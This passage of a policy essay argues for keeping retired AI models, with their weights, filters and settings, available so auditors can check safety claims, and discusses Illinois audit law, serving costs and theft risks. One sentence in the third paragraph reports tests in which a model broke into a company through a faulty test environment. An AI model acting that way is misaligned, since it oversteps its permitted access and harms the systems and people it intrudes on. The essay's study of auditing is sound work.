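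Claude Opus 3 is an exception, because Anthropic retired it in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its app and to API users who apply. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company intends to grant API access liberally but is not promising the same for every model. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users loved its character. It might be less likely to keep offering a model that had just embarrassed it, although researchers would have more reason to ask for that model.

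OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2025 that the company would keep GPT-4's weights on a special hard drive for future historians, but this was not a general policy. OpenAI also encrypted the research model involved in the Hugging Face attack, so the company presumably still has it. Meta and some other developers publish the weights of certain models, and anyone who has downloaded one can keep testing it even if the developer withdraws it.

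To check many safety claims, researchers would need the model's weights and the instructions, tools and filters that the company used with it at the time. Someone with Fable 5's weights but not its June 2026 filters could not establish whether those filters blocked dangerous requests. To repeat the tests in which Opus 4.7 broke into a company, researchers would need a version without its usual safeguards and the faulty test environment. They would also need to send enough requests to get a reliable result and have the right to publish it.

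Providers can also withdraw a model's settings. From the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, Anthropic rejects requests that set "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary. Researchers often set it to zero to make results easier to repeat. They can still use earlier versions of the API, but those also reject a changed temperature for Claude 4.7 and later models.

### Objections to keeping old models available

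Anthropic's main objection to keeping old models available is that the cost and complexity of serving models to the public rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. If Anthropic kept each model for five years instead of 14 months and released models at the same pace, it would have to serve about four times as many. It might pay much less if it loaded an old model only when a researcher asked for it, as it could for API access to Opus 3. Developers could also limit this service to the models whose safety claims matter most.

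Stored models are also a security risk, because a thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards and use the model without supervision. An old model is usually less useful to a criminal than the newest one, but it is still dangerous if it can help someone attack computer networks. Letting outsiders use the model creates more opportunities for theft than keeping it encrypted, and outside evaluators are also targets. A developer could reduce the risk by running the model on its own computers and letting researchers send it requests.

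That arrangement would also protect most trade secrets, since a researcher can test a model without seeing its weights or training data. The Illinois rules on working at the developer's premises are a similar compromise, but if auditors cannot copy what they see, nearly all the evidence stays with the company that has the most reason not to keep it. The state may also have to go to court to get an unredacted report.

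Finally, a yearly audit is slow for models that their developers may replace within months. If a developer made a false claim just after one audit, the next could be a year away, and the developer would then have up to 30 days after the auditors finished to publish the summary. The model would probably be close to retirement by then. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that specialists had only about a year and a half from the law's passage to build the expertise and infrastructure that the audits need.

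Auditors could still examine a retired model if the developer had kept a working copy. The Illinois act entitles them to see "all materials reasonably necessary" for their audit, which might include such a copy, but the act does not expressly require the developer to keep one.
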